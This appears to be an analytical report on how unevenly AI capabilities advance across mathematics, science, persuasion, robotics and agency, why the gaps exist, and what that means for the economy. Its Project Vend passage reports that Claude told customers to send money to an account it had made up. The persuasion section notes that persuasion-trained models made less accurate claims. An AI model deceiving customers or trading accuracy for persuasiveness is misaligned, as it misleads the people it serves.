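AI's clearest successes are in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Alpöge guided the approach, and Anthropic's model Claude found the proof, which is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day.

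Neither measure can score this proof. A time horizon requires a human completion time, and nobody had completed the task in 167 years of trying. The jaggedness index requires a human average and standard deviation, which are both zero when nobody succeeds, so the formula would divide by zero. Morris and colleagues designed the clipping partly to avoid infinite values, but a score clipped to 3 would rank the proof equal to a very good exam result.

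FrontierMath, a set of hard problems on which a version of GPT-5 mini scored 19%, has nearly stopped being useful for telling models apart. Benjamin Todd (2026), reviewing 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped*, had expected a best score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was more bullish than most predictions. Models reached 94% by September. Errors that large are a reason to doubt thresholds set in advance for a single capability level.

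Science is harder to place because it includes both answering questions and running experiments. On written questions in biology, chemistry and physics, the four-axis model put AI above every human tier. METR found that on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best models no longer did much worse on questions that take people longer, so METR could not reliably estimate the models' time horizons.

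In an experiment from December 2025, OpenAI and the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio used GPT-5 to improve a standard procedure for copying DNA. After several rounds of results, its version was 79 times as efficient. GPT-5 proposed the changes and interpreted the data, while human scientists did the bench work. This was a favourable case, close to a verifiable domain, because it involved a single procedure with a quick, measurable outcome. Still, it suggests that a scenario's chart should have at least two lines for science, one for reasoning about experiments and another for carrying them out.

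### Persuasion

Researchers measure persuasion by how far people's opinions move, so it has no time horizon. In one of the largest experiments, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had almost 77,000 people talk with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Training models specifically to persuade increased their effect by up to 51%, and better prompting increased it by up to 27%. Both methods mattered more than using a larger model or tailoring arguments to the individual. They also made the models' factual claims less accurate.

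This is good evidence for tracking persuasion separately. If developers can raise it by half through targeted training, it can improve while general capability stays the same. A party with modest resources and a strong interest in changing minds might reach a given level of persuasiveness before the leading laboratories, which mostly train for other things.

*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with paid human persuaders. Each tried to steer people taking an online quiz towards particular answers, and Claude succeeded more often, whether the answer was right or wrong.

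By 2025, AI was more persuasive than ordinary motivated people in short written conversations. Shifting the opinions of millions would be harder. Participants in both studies had agreed to take part and keep reading, whereas a voter can close the window. Quiz takers also have little attachment to their answers, and the people AI was compared with were not professional campaigners. The studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and today's are probably more persuasive.

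### Robotics

Two results from November 2026 give very different impressions of what robots can do. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid on ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a humanoid that picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success.

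Neither the 96% nor the 61% measures how much of the work on robots is done. DeepMind built its model for robots and showed it in a proof of concept on a factory job where the parts and movements repeat. Artificial Analysis tested models that nobody had designed primarily to control a body, which makes their performance striking. With 100 episodes, the 61% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way from chance alone. The uncertainty about robots in general is larger, because ten tasks are a small sample of physical work and a simulator leaves out much of what goes wrong in a real building.

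The same success rate is also less useful on a production line than in programming. If the 96% applied to each part, a robot that handled 1,000 parts in a shift would leave 40 for someone else to deal with, and a failure could stop the line. A programmer's assistant with that success rate would be excellent, because a failed program usually just needs a second attempt.

Neither result includes a human success rate, so neither can be used to calculate a jaggedness score. Both fit the UK's Trajectory 1 (repetitive work in controlled places) better than Trajectory 3 (complex work in changing surroundings). They don't show how quickly AI is moving from the first to the second.

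### Agency

Agency is the hardest of the five capabilities to separate from the others, because an agent always pursues a goal in some field. Task length measures part of agency. METR counts work as one long task only if it can't be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are not a 1,000-hour task. A long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault. By that standard, agency in software has grown as fast as the time horizon.

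Other parts of agency look much less advanced. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, describes tasks in METR's November update that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR chose these tasks because AI research depends on such judgements, such as when picking a research direction whose value may not become clear for months.

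*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a similar result from Epoch AI, which tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard it expects of an employee. This is one employer's standard, and the result doesn't show how narrowly each model missed it. But it does show that a model can lead a general scale and still fall short at ordinary professional work.

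The Remote Labor Index, published by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI in October 2025, applied a comparable standard to 240 real freelance projects, including design, animation, architecture and data analysis. People judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work, and the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. The median project had taken a freelancer 11.5 hours, and METR's curve would give a model with GPT-5's horizon about a 20% chance of completing a software task of that length. This gap suggests that agents in 2025 were much worse at producing drawings, videos and other varied files than at writing code. These first results are now more than a year old, so a scenario should not use them to describe 2026.

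Learning from experience may be the largest gap within agency. Epoch AI tests it with EBR-bench, in which models repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers. As of July 2026, Epoch AI saw little evidence that the models improved with practice, whereas most human players would improve over many games. Results from one game aren't conclusive, and a model might learn better in a setting closer to its training. Still, new employees become useful largely by learning on the job, so an agent that can finish a week-long task without learning from it differs from a human colleague in an important way.

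### Which comparisons are sound

The best model scored 56% on MirrorCode and 61% on the humanoid test, and OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting a few hours. These similar scores don't show that coding, robotics and research are at similar stages, because each score depends on how hard the tasks were. An easier set of chores for the humanoid could have made robotics look much further ahead of coding.

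Comparisons over time within one collection of tasks are much safer. The pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The long-run doubling time also stayed at 196 days when METR (2026) enlarged its task collection in January.

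A different set of tasks can change the level even more. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's approach to unusual machine-learning problems and gives a horizon of about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, three times METR's estimate, and 14.5 hours for GPT-5, more than six times METR's estimate. The horizon doubles every 4.8 months, which is within the range METR found in other fields.

These discrepancies suggest, as a rough rule, that a difference between two domains of less than a factor of about six may come from the choice of tasks. The spread from 50 to 200 minutes among mathematics, science questions and software in 2025 falls within that margin, so it does not support ranking the three fields. The 40- to 100-fold gap between those fields and computer use is well outside it.

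Even a sound ratio can mislead about how hard a gap is to close. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If computer use follows the same pattern, much of its 2025 gap lay in that range and could have closed quickly. Fithian's data cover only software tasks, so they cannot show whether computer use follows the pattern.

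### Whether the gaps are widening

The size of the gap between domains can depend on how it is measured. Suppose, using METR's rounded figures from 2025, that software starts at 100 minutes and computer use at 2 minutes, and that both double every 4 months. Suppose driving also starts at 100 minutes but doubles every 20 months. The table shows the arithmetic and is not a forecast.

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years |
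|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 100 minutes | 13 hours | 107 hours |
| Computer use | 2 minutes | 16 minutes | 2 hours |
| Driving | 100 minutes | 2.5 hours | 3.8 hours |
| Software divided by computer use | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Software divided by driving | 1 | 5 | 28 |

The difference in hours between software and computer use grows enormously, but the ratio stays the same and computer use remains just under two years behind. For most scenarios, the delay is the most useful of these three measures because it shows when the second domain will reach the first one's present level. Driving falls behind software on every measure. After one year, it would need four more years to reach the level software had reached by then, and after two years it would need eight.

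The 2025 cross-domain figures show one gap holding steady and another widening. METR found no field in which exponential growth had clearly slowed, but it had data on very few fields with short time horizons and could not tell whether such fields usually catch up or stagnate.

Newer evidence suggests a widening gap between work that a computer can check and work that needs judgement. Software horizons have kept doubling every few months, while Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. These data cover only four months at one company, and the mix of tasks may have changed, since people tend to hand over harder work as agents improve. The judgement tasks in METR's update are too new to have a trend.

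The gap has narrowed on visual puzzles, where Gemini went from well below the human average to above it in one generation. This is a reason not to treat any weakness as permanent. For persuasion and household robots, any claim that the gap is widening or narrowing is an assumption, because nobody has yet repeated the same test on several generations of AI and compared the results with people's.

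## Why progress is uneven and whether the gaps will close

A scenario author who gives robotics its own capability track needs a view on why it lags behind coding. If the cause is a shortage of recorded examples of hands moving objects, the gap should shrink as companies record more. But if robotics lags because AI needs far more practice than people do, closing that gap will leave many others open. Researchers' explanations for uneven progress include whether work can be graded automatically, the supply of training data, developers' priorities, the consequences of mistakes, and context or physical experience that models lack.

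### Automatic grading

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems many times, and training makes the attempts that earned a reward more likely. In a verifiable domain, a program can set the reward at 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Automatic grading matters because there are so many attempts to grade. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models for 200 rounds, each with 512 mathematics problems and 16 answers per problem, or about 1.6 million answers. A program can grade these at almost no cost, while lawyers grading the same number of legal answers would need about 270,000 hours at ten minutes each.

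Recent successes fit this explanation. According to *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026), AI has made discoveries fastest in code, mathematics, algorithm design, theorem proving and simulation-based science, where results can be checked automatically and with little effort. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* cautions that the speed-up since the first reasoning models may not extend to tasks that are harder to check.

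Cotra's forecasts for 2026 offer a rough test. In January, Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of solving the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and the same chance of organising a child's birthday party for about 20 guests. Cotra gave it about a 20% chance of writing a paper good enough for a top mathematics or computer science journal, and the same chance of organising a wedding for 100 guests. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reviews these forecasts as of 13 August. Several AI systems had achieved perfect Olympiad results. AI had also settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions, so Cotra considered the forecast about the paper beaten in spirit, though AI might still explain its results too badly to write one. It was unclear whether AI could organise the party, and it was still far from being able to organise the wedding.

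Cotra, a well-informed forecaster, had thought AI was equally likely to achieve certain tasks, but within eight months it had achieved the ones with checkable results first. Cotra still rated logistics tasks, such as party planning, as roughly on track for the end of the year, so the gap opened because mathematics advanced faster than expected.

A task can become easier to check as models improve. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested whether 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, could reproduce the same AI safety experiment, and graded every attempt against a checklist of 14 requirements. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed overall, but models met more and more of the requirements from GPT-3.5 onwards. In 2023, the attempts were so bad that an automatic grader could hardly have told them apart, so the task would have looked unsuitable for reinforcement learning. The same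 checklist later separated good attempts from bad ones.

That was a single task, mostly programming, with a known right answer. Nobody can write a similar checklist for whether a research direction will prove important in five years. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify with dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. One commenter on it expects AI to automate tasks that are merely expensive to check much sooner than other hard-to-verify tasks. A scenario could reasonably have AI automate work that is checked by expensive laboratory tests before it automates long-range strategy.

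### Whether training in one field improves others

Automatic grading would matter much less if skills learned in mathematics carried over to law or event planning. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Toner argues that how far AI progresses in the next couple of years will depend largely on whether skills carry over in this way and on how many fields beyond mathematics and coding have work that computers can grade.

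In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran something close to the experiment that would distinguish the deep world from the contingent one. They trained three copies of a small model on 40,000 problems each, one on mathematics, one on programming and one on other subjects. No copy improved significantly overall in the fields it had not been trained on. The mathematics copy got better at programming but worse at questions that draw on knowledge of law, medicine and finance. They also tested 18 existing models. Those trained on mathematics, code or both gained about 11 percentage points in mathematics and 6 in code, and lost 0.3 points on the knowledge questions.

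*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B, an openly available model, on mathematics alone. Its score on graduate-level science questions rose from 42.6% to 57.7%, and its programming score rose from 29.7% to 40.6%. Its average on four tests that need little reasoning rose from 45.7% to 53.2%, though more than half of that gain came from a single test of conversational questions. The training method made a large difference, because when the researchers instead trained the model to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions, it improved at mathematics but its average on the four tests fell to 21.1%.

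The encouraging result may partly reflect the choice of model. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and Gemma, an open model from Google, on mathematics problems from Huan and colleagues' collection. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

Cheng and colleagues explain this by the strategies a model already has. Suppose a model uses strategy A in 50% of its attempts at a new kind of problem, B in 30% and C in 20%, and mathematics training favours A and B. In their idealised theory, C disappears and the ratio of A to B stays the same, so B's share rises to 37.5%. If only B solves the new problem, the success rate rises from 30% to 37.5%. If only C solves it, the rate falls from 20% to zero. With S for the strategies that training favours, M for those that work on the new problem and P₀ for probabilities before training, the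 chance of choosing a working strategy afterwards is

P = P₀(S and M) / P₀(S)

The same training can therefore help one model and harm another, because they start with different tendencies. Real models change less drastically than the theory suggests. Across 240 questions, the Qwen model used an average of 2.66 different strategies per question after training, down from 3.24. About 13% of its answers used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 earlier attempts at the same question, so training also brought out approaches that had been rare or absent.

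Yin, Fu and colleagues tested transfer in both directions in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026). They trained copies of a small Qwen model on 5,000 prompts each, using either a program that checked the answer or a reward model (a second AI trained on people's preferences between responses). The last column of the table shows how often another AI, acting as judge, preferred the model's open-ended answers to a reference model's.

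| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, automatic checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Training on chat improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. Training on mathematics improved open-ended answers about half as much as training on chat did. Training on more checkable questions would probably not have closed that gap, since a similar model trained on 46 times as many reached only 30.3%.

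A learned grader, called a reward model, worked well for conversation, which weakens the idea that AI can improve only where a program can check the answer. But a reward model can reward only what people notice when they read an answer. It might teach AI to write a business plan that investors like, which is easier than writing one that makes money.

Mathematics and programming usually improved together in these experiments, but even that link is unreliable. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that mathematics training helped with puzzles but hindered coding, and *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that mathematics training left code and science scores flat at every model size tested. A scenario author could defend a loose link between the coding and mathematics tracks, but the experiments give much less reason to assume that progress in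 either will advance legal or medical work.

All these models were small and briefly trained by the standards of the leading developers, so the results may not apply to frontier models. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026) describes a similar disappointment with those models. The first reasoning models were much better at mathematics and code, but they could not suddenly book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee at an AI company concluded that it was basically ruled out that skills learned on checkable work would transfer easily to work that can't be checked.

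By August 2026, that conclusion looked too strong. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) treats the question as open. Models had improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that developers probably never trained them on, and they rebuilt software nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. Both tasks have checkable answers, so the results show flexible reasoning but don't show that it extends to judgement.

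### Training data and developers' priorities

A model also learns from the text it is trained on before reinforcement learning begins. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that models improved at mathematics, code and science when trained on other domains, but improved at logic puzzles, simulation and work with tables mainly when trained on those tasks directly. It attributes the difference to the earlier text, which contains more mathematics, code and science. On this account, reinforcement learning mostly draws out knowledge the model already has.

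Developers can buy some of the missing data. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) says they pay experts to supply examples of expert reasoning, and argues that needing so much effort suggests models still lack the core of human learning. Its clearest example is robotics. People can learn to operate today's robots by remote control with very little training, and the robots then do useful work. The hardware is evidently good enough, but robots still lack AI that can learn with as little practice as a person needs.

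Data gaps can close in two ways. Companies can collect examples field by field, which would fill the gaps one at a time, in an order that depends on spending. A scenario with separate tracks suits this case. Someone can also invent a more efficient learner, which could fill many gaps at once and would suit a scenario where the capability floor rises suddenly.

Spending also depends on what developers want. Cotra worries that they will direct AI mainly at AI research and hardware and won't bother building a great personal assistant, because that is hard now and would be much easier later. In that case, weak assistants would be a poor guide to how capable AI was inside the companies. The pattern of strengths that Epoch AI named Claudiness is weak evidence for this explanation.

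### Costly errors, missing context and physical work

*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Cotra and Narayanan from April 2025, adds that errors do more harm in some tasks than in others. Narayanan found AI tools that write research reports more useful than agents that shop, because a report is only text and a purchase has consequences. An agent that succeeds on half its attempts would have a 99.9% chance of producing at least one correct proof in ten independent attempts, with a program to check them. It would have only a 50% chance of buying a plane ticket correctly, because it gets one attempt.

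Toner's examples include Project Vend, in which Anthropic had Claude run a small shop for its staff. The model could set prices, choose stock and chat with customers. But it also hesitated over an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, sold metal cubes at a loss and sometimes told customers to send money to an account it had made up. Reliability needs to be measured separately from capability, and Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say in *New Paper* that the industry has neither good tools for measuring it nor a good definition of it.

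Toner adds hostile settings to the reasons for uneven progress. A scientist using an AI assistant wants the experiment to work, but an agent on the open web can meet people trying to trick it, and a military system faces an enemy with strong reasons to trick it. An ability may therefore be ready for use in laboratories years before it is ready for military use.

Context is another obstacle. A programmer can paste a whole codebase into a model. Toner contrasts this with a colleague who manages research grants at Georgetown University and has to know which guidance is out of date, which office can approve an exception and whom to phone rather than email. Much of that knowledge is not written down, and a system built to handle it at Georgetown might be of little use at another university.

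Even programmers rely on unwritten knowledge. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) describes a 2025 trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on software they had worked on for an average of five years. They were 19% slower when they could use AI, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 39%, but believed they were 20% faster. Their familiarity with the code is a plausible reason for the slowdown, although the trial did not isolate its effect. The 19% figure no longer describes current tools, and METR's 2026 follow-up became unreliable because developers refused to work without AI.

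Even within one science, jobs differ in how much physical experience they require. Robots can already mix some new materials and measure their properties automatically. But Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts in a machine shop, figures out why they don't quite work, and builds others. An older colleague could advise him by video call. That would make the advice a "cognitive" task, but it would still draw on 40 or 50 years of handling equipment.

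Toner concludes that AI may keep improving while remaining bad at important things, because these obstacles differ between fields and need not disappear together. This argument is compatible with AI eventually exceeding people at everything, and with severe disruption before then. Its weakness is that Toner doesn't indicate how long each obstacle will last. Ordinary progress could fix two of Toner's 2025 examples, counting crossed lines and clicking the right button, without a new theory of learning.

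### The case that unevenness is a passing stage

Some people who expect the gaps to close think AI's strengths and weaknesses will even out. Tomas Pueyo, whose diagram Ethan Mollick discusses in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, instead expects the unevenness to stop mattering because human ability stays roughly fixed while AI's keeps growing. An AI could be worse at running a vending machine than at other tasks and still run it better than any person. The jaggedness index might then stay high even after AI had passed human level in every domain.

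Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, observes that the gap between AI's best and worst performance is growing, because the best keeps improving while the worst is still well below human level. By the time AI's worst performance matches people's, its average will be far above theirs, so a government that waited until then to act would not be cautious. None of this shows that AI's worst performance will improve soon.

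Cotra suggests that unreliable agents mostly lack one or two general abilities, especially noticing their own mistakes and learning from few examples. If those abilities reached human level, agents could fix many specific weaknesses without a large dataset for each. In Cotra's example, 10 million rounds of practice on video games might reduce the real-world examples needed to train an AI lawyer from 10 million to 10,000. Companies regard such a general learner as their top goal, so the gaps between domains could close all at once. The gaps could also close if companies automate AI research and have AI fix its own weaknesses.

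Narayanan replies that much of the learning must happen inside organisations doing real tasks, which limits the speed of progress however good the models are in a laboratory. The 2025 and 2026 transfer experiments support Narayanan, at least for small models. So does Epoch AI's board-game test, in which models improved little or not at all with practice. But Cotra's argument is about a learner that does not yet exist, so today's failures count against it only if they persist as models and training are scaled up.

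### Reverse salients

Mollick, who helped coin the term "jagged frontier", takes a position between the two. The historian Thomas Hughes used the term "reverse salient" for a single technical or social problem that stalls a system's development, as often happened with electrical systems. Mollick applies the idea to AI. One weakness can hold back many uses, so developers concentrate on it, and when they fix it the whole system improves suddenly.

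Presentation slides are an example. For over a year, AI had been able to summarise a book and choose what to put on each slide, but it had to build the slides by writing code, and they came out dull. Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro then became good enough to draw a whole slide, including the text, as one picture. Better images suddenly made that existing ability useful in many styles and formats. Mollick thinks memory, learning on the job or physical action could improve next, and that outsiders will get little warning.

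Reverse salients explain why a gap can look permanent and then close within months, but they don't imply that all gaps will close. Developers knew how to improve image quality, and people could easily see whether it had improved. Permanent memory may be harder, and Mollick notes that each advance so far has left further tasks that still need people. The idea suggests that capability in a domain can stay flat for years and then jump, which a scenario can't show if it gives each domain a steady rate of progress.

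### What to expect by the end of 2028

The predictions below for the next two years are inferred from the arguments of Toner, Mollick, Cotra and Narayanan, none of whom gave dated forecasts of how uneven AI capabilities will be.

| View | By the end of 2028 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Unevenness lasts | AI pulls further ahead in checkable work, while hostile, physical and context-heavy work improves at its own pace | Models trained mostly on code and simulations become reliable at many untrained, messy jobs |
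| Weak spots close in jumps | One or two old weaknesses, perhaps memory, disappear within months while others remain | Heavy spending on a known weakness brings only slow gains, or one advance removes nearly all of them |
| Unevenness is a passing stage | AI learns new work from few examples, and its weakest abilities rise together | Each new field still needs its own large dataset, grader and period of practice in real workplaces |

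Narayanan has named three kinds of evidence that would change the first view. The first is a real-world skill developed mostly in a laboratory, such as driving, planning a wedding or drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client. The second is an agent that does such work reliably but too slowly and expensively to sell, which would be "super convincing" because Narayanan does not expect cost to remain a barrier for long. The third is evidence that AI companies are letting their own systems lead teams and move large sums of money. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan still held that AI should be understood as a normal technology, whose effects spread gradually, unless some discontinuity intervenes.

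Cotra's January forecasts show that someone can expect unevenness to pass without being confident that it will pass quickly. Planned Obsolescence gives a 5% chance that by the end of 2026 a single system will outperform the world's leading expert in every domain. Planning a wedding end to end would be a better early test than reaching that level, because it combines errors that cost money, vendors who may not cooperate and preferences that nobody has written down. Success would be stronger evidence against lasting unevenness if the developer had not trained the model to plan weddings.

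## How the weakest capability limits economic effects

If an AI could plan every part of a wedding except haggling with vendors, the couple would still have to haggle, and the time they saved would depend mainly on how long that took. Most paid work also has parts that would limit the time saved if AI couldn't do them. Two futures with the same average AI capability can therefore have very different economies, depending on which tasks AI can't do.

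### Why the average misleads

Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of speeding up part of a process. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, the speed of the whole changes by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI speeds up 80% of a 100-hour project tenfold. Those 80 hours shrink to 8 and the other 20 don't change, so the project takes 28 hours and is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 hours, so the speed-up can't be more than fivefold.

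Output behaves in a similar way when tasks are complements, meaning that more of one is worth little without more of the other. Take a building firm that needs design and construction in equal measure, with a productivity of 1 at each before AI. In one future, AI raises design to 10 and leaves construction at 1. In another, it raises both to 5.5. The ordinary average is 5.5 in both futures, but the harmonic mean, a simple way to combine complements, gives

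2 / (1/10 + 1/1) = 1.8

2 / (1/5.5 + 1/5.5) = 5.5

The firm with the even AI produces three times as much. Improving what AI already does best hardly helps the other firm. Doubling its design productivity to 20 raises output from 1.8 to 1.9, while doubling its construction productivity to 2 raises output to 3.3.

The weak task matters less the more easily the firm can make up for it with the strong one. Economists measure this ease with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is below 1 for complements.

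| Elasticity of substitution | Output with productivities of 10 and 1 | Output with 5.5 and 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (tasks are interchangeable) | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 (the harmonic mean) | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 5.5 |
| 0 (the scarcer task sets output) | 1.0 | 5.5 |

Human workers set a lower limit on these productivities. If a robot lays bricks at a fifth of a bricklayer's speed for the same cost, the firm keeps its bricklayers and productivity in bricklaying stays at 1. The robot could become four times as fast and the firm would still keep them, because the robot would still be slower. A capability track for construction robots can therefore rise for years with no economic effect, then start to have one within one or two upgrades.

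### Growth when every task is essential

Jones (2026) points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* that people today have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than people did in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide what to compute. Jones and Tonetti (2026) build a model of the US economy around this observation in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* In the model, firms need every task done and give each one to a machine or a person, whichever is cheaper. The tasks that hold back the rest are the "weak links".

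Suppose AI became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share c of all costs, and nothing else changed. In the model, output would rise by a factor of

(1 / (1 − c))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. Infinite productivity there would raise GDP by about 2% if σ were 0.5, and by less than 1% at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. They also consider infinite productivity in cognitive work, which they represent as half of all paid labour, or about a third of GDP. At σ = 0.3, the formula gives a gain of about 19% (their paper has 18%). At 0.5 the gain is 50%, and at 0.75 GDP more than triples. The conclusion that automating cognitive work would do little for the economy therefore depends heavily on σ, which nobody can measure directly for tasks AI has yet to take over.

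A longer-run version of the model also lets machines automate research. Automation produces more ideas, the ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that across American business, machines have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. If that continues, annual growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, where the lead is 9.5 points, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In that case, incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

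Wages in the model depend on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If people must always do 3% of tasks, capital's share of income eventually falls to zero and almost all income goes to workers, although growth slows to the pace at which people improve. If machines can do every task, capital's share rises to 100%. With machines improving at their historical pace, growth would look the same in both cases for the next 75 years. Other assumptions can be worse for workers. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), growth explodes while wages stagnate in the long run.

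The historical estimates are less certain than the projections suggest. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate when machines took over which tasks, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The March draft also warns that its numbers may change, and they seem to have changed already. A July response, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), quotes 13% growth by 2040 for the fastest case. It forecasts at least 30% instead, mainly because automation could come sooner than Jones assumes. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement about growth to different views on whether weak links are a serious constraint.

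### What partial automation does to a job

The same reasoning applies within a single job. In a 1993 paper, the economist Michael Kremer modeled production in which one bad component ruins the whole. He named the model after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives everyday examples, such as a cook who follows most of a recipe's steps or a drummer who is mostly on the beat.

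In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) calculate a job's value by multiplying the qualities of all its tasks, and they let the worker move time from automated tasks to the others. In an invented example, a worker spends ten hours a week on each of four tasks. Quality rises in proportion to hours, and ten hours gives a quality of 1, so the job is worth 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. An AI that did all four tasks at quality 0.9 would produce only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66. But if it did just two, the worker could spend twice as long on each of the others, and the job would be worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 2 × 2 = 3.24.

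If AI later takes over a third task, the worker can give all 40 hours to the last one and do it at quality 4. Replacing the worker then improves the result only if AI is more than four times as good at that task as the worker originally was. In real work, extra time has diminishing returns (a tenth draft is rarely twice as good as a fifth), and a firm may accept worse quality if AI is cheap enough. Still, the example shows how partial automation can raise workers' income, as Gans and Goldfarb find, because the tasks AI does well make the remaining human tasks more valuable.

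They also conclude that common measures of a job's "exposure" to AI overstate job losses when tasks are complements, because these measures add up the risk task by task. A job in which AI can do 75% of the tasks may be safer and better paid than one in which it can do 50%.

However, employment in an occupation can fall even as its workers become more productive. If each worker produces 3.6 times as much and customers buy only twice as much, employers need 44% fewer workers. Those who keep their jobs could be paid more than before, while many of their colleagues lose theirs.

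### More code than finished software

Software is the best place to look for these effects because coding is one of AI's strongest capabilities and developers leave a record of each stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, to avoid comparing adopters with people who might be using AI privately.

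| Tools adopted | Increase in commits (saved sets of changes) |
|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 40% |
| Autocomplete and agents that work alongside the developer | 140% |
| Both, plus agents that work unattended | 180% |

Developers worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases, the finished versions that users can install. Agents that work alongside a developer were estimated to increase lines of code by 741%, pull requests (changes submitted for review) by 65% and releases by 20%.

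Comparing 180% with 30% slightly exaggerates the loss. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers calculated no release effect for unattended agents, because those agents cannot release software themselves. For the tools with both figures, the comparison is between 140% more commits and 30% more releases, which is still a steep drop.

Demirer and colleagues explain it with a chain of stages in which people have to review, combine and test what the previous stage produced. Their results fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. Under the formula that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy, if code accounted for half of the next stage's inputs by value, infinite code would raise that stage's output by only 26%. Although 0.25 is close to the growth model's 0.3, it does not independently confirm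 that model, because it describes stages of programming rather than every kind of work.

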